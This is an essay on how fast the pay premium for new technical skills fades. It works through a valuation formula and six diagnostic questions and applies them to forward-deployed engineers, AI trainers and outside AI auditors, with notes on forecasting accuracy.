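Keypunching outlasted the forecast as data entry, because people still had to type data into computers after punched cards disappeared. The number of data entry keyers, the closest later category, rose from 369,000 in 1984 to 414,000 in 1995.

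The manufacturers' incentive was therefore a good guide to the direction of change but not to its timing. Someone who became a computer operator in 1974 had about ten years of rapid growth ahead, while someone who started in 1984, encouraged by another optimistic projection, joined a trade close to its peak.

### Six questions

The historical cases suggest six questions about a new technical job.

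1. What gap does the worker fill? A job that makes up for one shortcoming in one tool, like the flight navigator's, is at more risk than one that covers varied problems, like the electrician's.
2. Do the people who make the tool want to close the gap? They have most reason to when the worker's pay is a large part of what customers spend on using the tool.
3. How long does the skill take to learn, and how many people already have a similar one? Newcomers remove a premium quickly if they can learn the skill in months or switch from a neighboring trade.
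4. If the product gets cheaper, will customers buy enough more of it to need more of this worker's own task? Typesetters gained in this way, but pinsetters did not.
5. Does a law, a contract or the risk of a lawsuit require a person? A rule can preserve a job for decades, as it did for flight engineers, but the extra pay can disappear when the rule changes.
6. What other work does the skill open? The answer does not slow the fall in the premium, but it affects how much the worker loses.

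One answer can override the others, so adding them up like votes would be a mistake. If a tool's makers close the gap completely, the job will disappear even if demand grows, unless a rule protects it.

The answers can help a forecaster choose a range for the premium decay rate, the share of the premium lost each year. The pay gaps for technology-linked job titles imply a loss of about 4% to 17% a year. The best-paid chauffeurs lost their premium faster, within about a decade. The rate belongs above the 4% to 17% range for a job that fills a narrow gap, takes little time to learn and has toolmakers working to replace it. It may belong near the bottom of the range for a job that the law protects, with a separate allowance for the chance that the law changes.

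### What a skill is worth

The decay rate matters because a skill's value depends on future premiums as well as today's:

V = P / (r + d)

The value of a skill today is V = P / (r + d), where P is the premium over the coming year, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the premium decays each year. Suppose a skill pays an extra $30,000 over the coming year and the interest rate is 5%. The skill is worth 30,000 / 0.10 = $300,000 if the premium shrinks by 5% a year, but 30,000 / 0.40 = $75,000 if it shrinks by 35% a year.

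The formula assumes that the premium falls by the same share every year and that the worker keeps using the skill for the same number of hours. A formula based on hourly pay would miss the income lost by a Flash specialist whose hourly rate held steady while the work disappeared. The formula also ignores taxes, the cost of learning the skill and the end of the worker's career. If the worker has 20 years left, the $300,000 falls to about $260,000, but the $75,000 barely changes because nearly all of it comes in the first few years.

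The formula also works for a premium that ends suddenly. A 35% chance each year that a machine or a new rule eliminates the premium gives the same average value as a steady loss of 35% a year. A premium that stays at $30,000 for 15 years and then disappears is worth about $311,000, and one that lasts three years about $82,000.

Forecasters usually know today's premium better than its decay rate, and the decay rate matters more.

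| Premium today | Loses 5% a year | Loses 15% a year | Loses 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $30,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| $40,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

Not knowing whether a skill's pay premium is $20,000 or $40,000 makes the skill's value uncertain by a factor of two, and not knowing whether the premium shrinks by 5% or 35% a year makes it uncertain by a factor of four. A $20,000 premium that shrinks by 5% a year is worth twice as much as a $40,000 premium that shrinks by 35%.

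Two years of pay data is not enough to show how fast a premium is shrinking. If job ads show a premium of $30,000 one year and $24,000 the next, the implied decay rate is 20% a year. But if each figure could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to about 35%. Changes in the length of training courses, or in what beginners can do with the latest version of the tool, may be more informative.

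Using an average decay rate gives the wrong answer too. If rates of 5% and 35% are equally likely, the $30,000 premium is worth $187,500 on average, but the average rate of 20% gives only $120,000. The average value also hides the risk. A course that costs $100,000 would pay off on average, but half of the students would lose $25,000.

### Forward-deployed engineers, AI trainers and AI auditors

The table gives rough answers to the six questions for forward-deployed engineers, AI trainers (people paid to write and grade examples for models) and outside AI auditors, who check whether a developer's safety controls work as claimed.

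| | Forward-deployed engineer | AI trainer | Outside AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | clients' systems all differ | models lack good examples and judgments | outsiders cannot rely on the developer's word |
| Do toolmakers want to close it? | yes, because it slows sales | yes, that is the purpose of the work | they want cheaper audits |
| Learning the skill | takes years, but many programmers are close | quick for routine grading, years for expert credentials | needs technical and auditing skills |
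| More work if it gets cheaper? | probably | while harder tasks remain | little, if rules set the number of audits |
| Does a rule require it? | no | no | increasingly |
| Other work | software, consulting | experts have their own profession | security, software testing, accounting |

The variety of clients' systems suggests that the pay premium for forward-deployed engineers will decay slowly, but the toolmakers' incentive and the large supply of programmers suggest faster decay. A decay rate of 10% to 30% a year seems reasonable. Each $10,000 of premium would be worth about $67,000 at 10% and $29,000 at 30%. These engineers can also go back to ordinary software work, so they have less to lose than flight navigators did.

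The work of AI trainers is unusual because it is meant to reduce the next model's need for the same help. Only some trainers can stay useful by moving to harder tasks. Suppose a lawyer who would otherwise earn $120,000 a year gets a 20% premium for grading, or $24,000. If the premium shrinks by 35% a year, it is worth $60,000 overall. That can still be a good deal, because the lawyer spent years learning law but needs little time to learn grading. Routine graders start with almost no premium, so they have little pay to lose, but they may have no profession to return to when the projects end.

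Demand for outside auditors comes largely from rules. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work without agreed standards to check against. The agreement puts into practice a set of voluntary commitments from September, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*

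An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law of its kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Better AI could do much of an auditor's testing, but it would not make a developer's own claims more trustworthy. The need for an independent check should therefore outlast many technical jobs, though each audit could take far fewer hours of human work. Even if independent audits are required, accounting firms, security companies and AI researchers could compete to do them, much as pilots and flight engineers fought over the third seat in the cockpit.

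There may not be many of these jobs. If six companies each needed 20 auditors, that would be 120 people, and a few big customers would have a lot of power over pay. The premium would also depend on politics. Suppose a premium that starts at $40,000 a year and shrinks by 5% a year is worth $400,000. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the rule ends and the premium disappears, the value falls to about $205,000. A voluntary commitment is probably more likely to end than a state law.

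### Choosing what to learn

The formula gives the value of a skill on the day someone finishes learning it, but the premium also shrinks while they are learning. With 5% interest, a two-year course reduces the value of the $300,000 skill to about $246,000 on the day the student enrolls, and the value of the fast-fading $75,000 skill to about $29,000, before fees and lost pay. If the fast-fading skill took only six months to learn, it would be worth about $59,000 at enrollment.

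Long courses therefore make most sense for skills that many employers will want for many years, such as programming or knowledge of law. It is safer to learn a particular AI tool quickly, preferably in paid work. Many Flash developers learned their next skill this way.

The gap in value between the slow-fading and fast-fading skills is also much smaller for someone five years from retirement than for a 25-year-old. For the older worker, the slow-fading skill is worth about $118,000 and the fast-fading one about $68,000.

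Schools face a further problem, because AI may make a skill both easier to teach and less valuable. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models an education planner who sees that AI speeds up teaching but does not foresee its effect on pay. Suppose two skills each pay $10 per unit learned, and students learn one unit of either in an hour. If an AI tutor doubles what they learn of the first skill, an hour of it is worth $20 at current pay, so the planner moves hours to it from the second. But if AI at work has cut the first skill's pay to $4 a unit by the time the students graduate, that hour was worth only $8.

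The planner can still be right. If pay falls only to $6 a unit, the hour is worth $12, and the first skill is still the better choice. In this example, teaching the skill is a mistake only if pay falls by more than half. Peterson's full model has diminishing returns to extra hours, so the planner shifts time gradually, and the mismatch grows as AI spreads through workplaces.

The model assumes that the skills easiest to teach with AI are also the ones AI replaces. To test this, Peterson asked 20 educators to rate how much AI would help in teaching various skills, and used a language model to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work. The two rankings agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.377. Skills with fixed procedures and easily checked answers scored high on both.

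This is weak evidence because the sample was small and not random, and both rankings may reflect the same popular beliefs about AI. The survey also does not show that schools ignore future pay. But the concern fits the question about what toolmakers want to automate, since a program can often learn to do a task that it can teach and mark.

Peterson also suggests that schools could steer students into a middle level of skill that pays badly. In coding, for example, basic knowledge may help people use AI and advanced knowledge may help them supervise it, while AI does the work in between. A school that only raised beginners to that middle level would improve their test scores but not their pay.

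Peterson proposes giving schools better forecasts of which skills employers will want. But in one earlier evaluation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was right only 58% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy. Given that record, schools may do better to keep courses on specific tools short and easy to replace than to rely on one long-term forecast.

### The case against reasoning from these cases

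The historical evidence covers about a dozen trades, which people remember partly because they vanished. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible sets of answers, so a dozen cases cannot show how the answers combine.

The six questions can also be used to explain almost any outcome afterwards, including exceptions such as the flight engineers' varied work and the linotype operators' long run on a single machine. A forecaster at the time would have had to know which answers would matter most.

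The cases differ from one another in pay systems, laws and alternatives for workers, but a more important difference is that AI may be able to take over new tasks soon after they appear. The linotype, for example, set type but never became able to edit the newspaper. If AI can take over new tasks that quickly, past decay rates will be too low for a forecast about AI skills, and studying the old trades more closely will not correct them.

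Careful reasoning about technology may not predict employment better than a simple trend line. Carey and Kasunic found that extending each occupation's past employment in a straight line came closer than the bureau's projection for 46 of the 64 occupations. The line missed some of the others so badly that its average error, weighted by employment, was slightly larger, at 15.1% against 14.1%. But new jobs have too little history for a reliable trend line, and one drawn for prompt engineers in early 2023 would have pointed almost straight up.

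Some evidence suggests that asking what machines can do improves a forecast. Atalay found that the bureau's projections explained 25.6% of the variation in how fast occupations grew between 2010 and 2019. Adding one measure of how easily computers could automate each occupation raised that to about a third. Those were established occupations, and most of the variation remained unexplained, so this is better evidence for asking the questions than for any particular decay rate.

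Forecasters can test whether the questions work for new jobs by making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The bureau's career handbook once described expected job growth to young people in terms such as "slow" or "rapid", each defined by a percentage range. This let reviewers check the predictions, and they found that the handbook had predicted slow growth for telephone operators just before a steep decline.

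A forecast for an AI job could be equally specific. It might give a 60% chance that, in December 2028, US ads for forward-deployed engineers will offer at least 15% more pay than ads for software engineers with the same experience. Scoring a hundred such forecasts, for ordinary new job titles chosen in advance, would test the six questions better than adding another famous trade to the historical cases.
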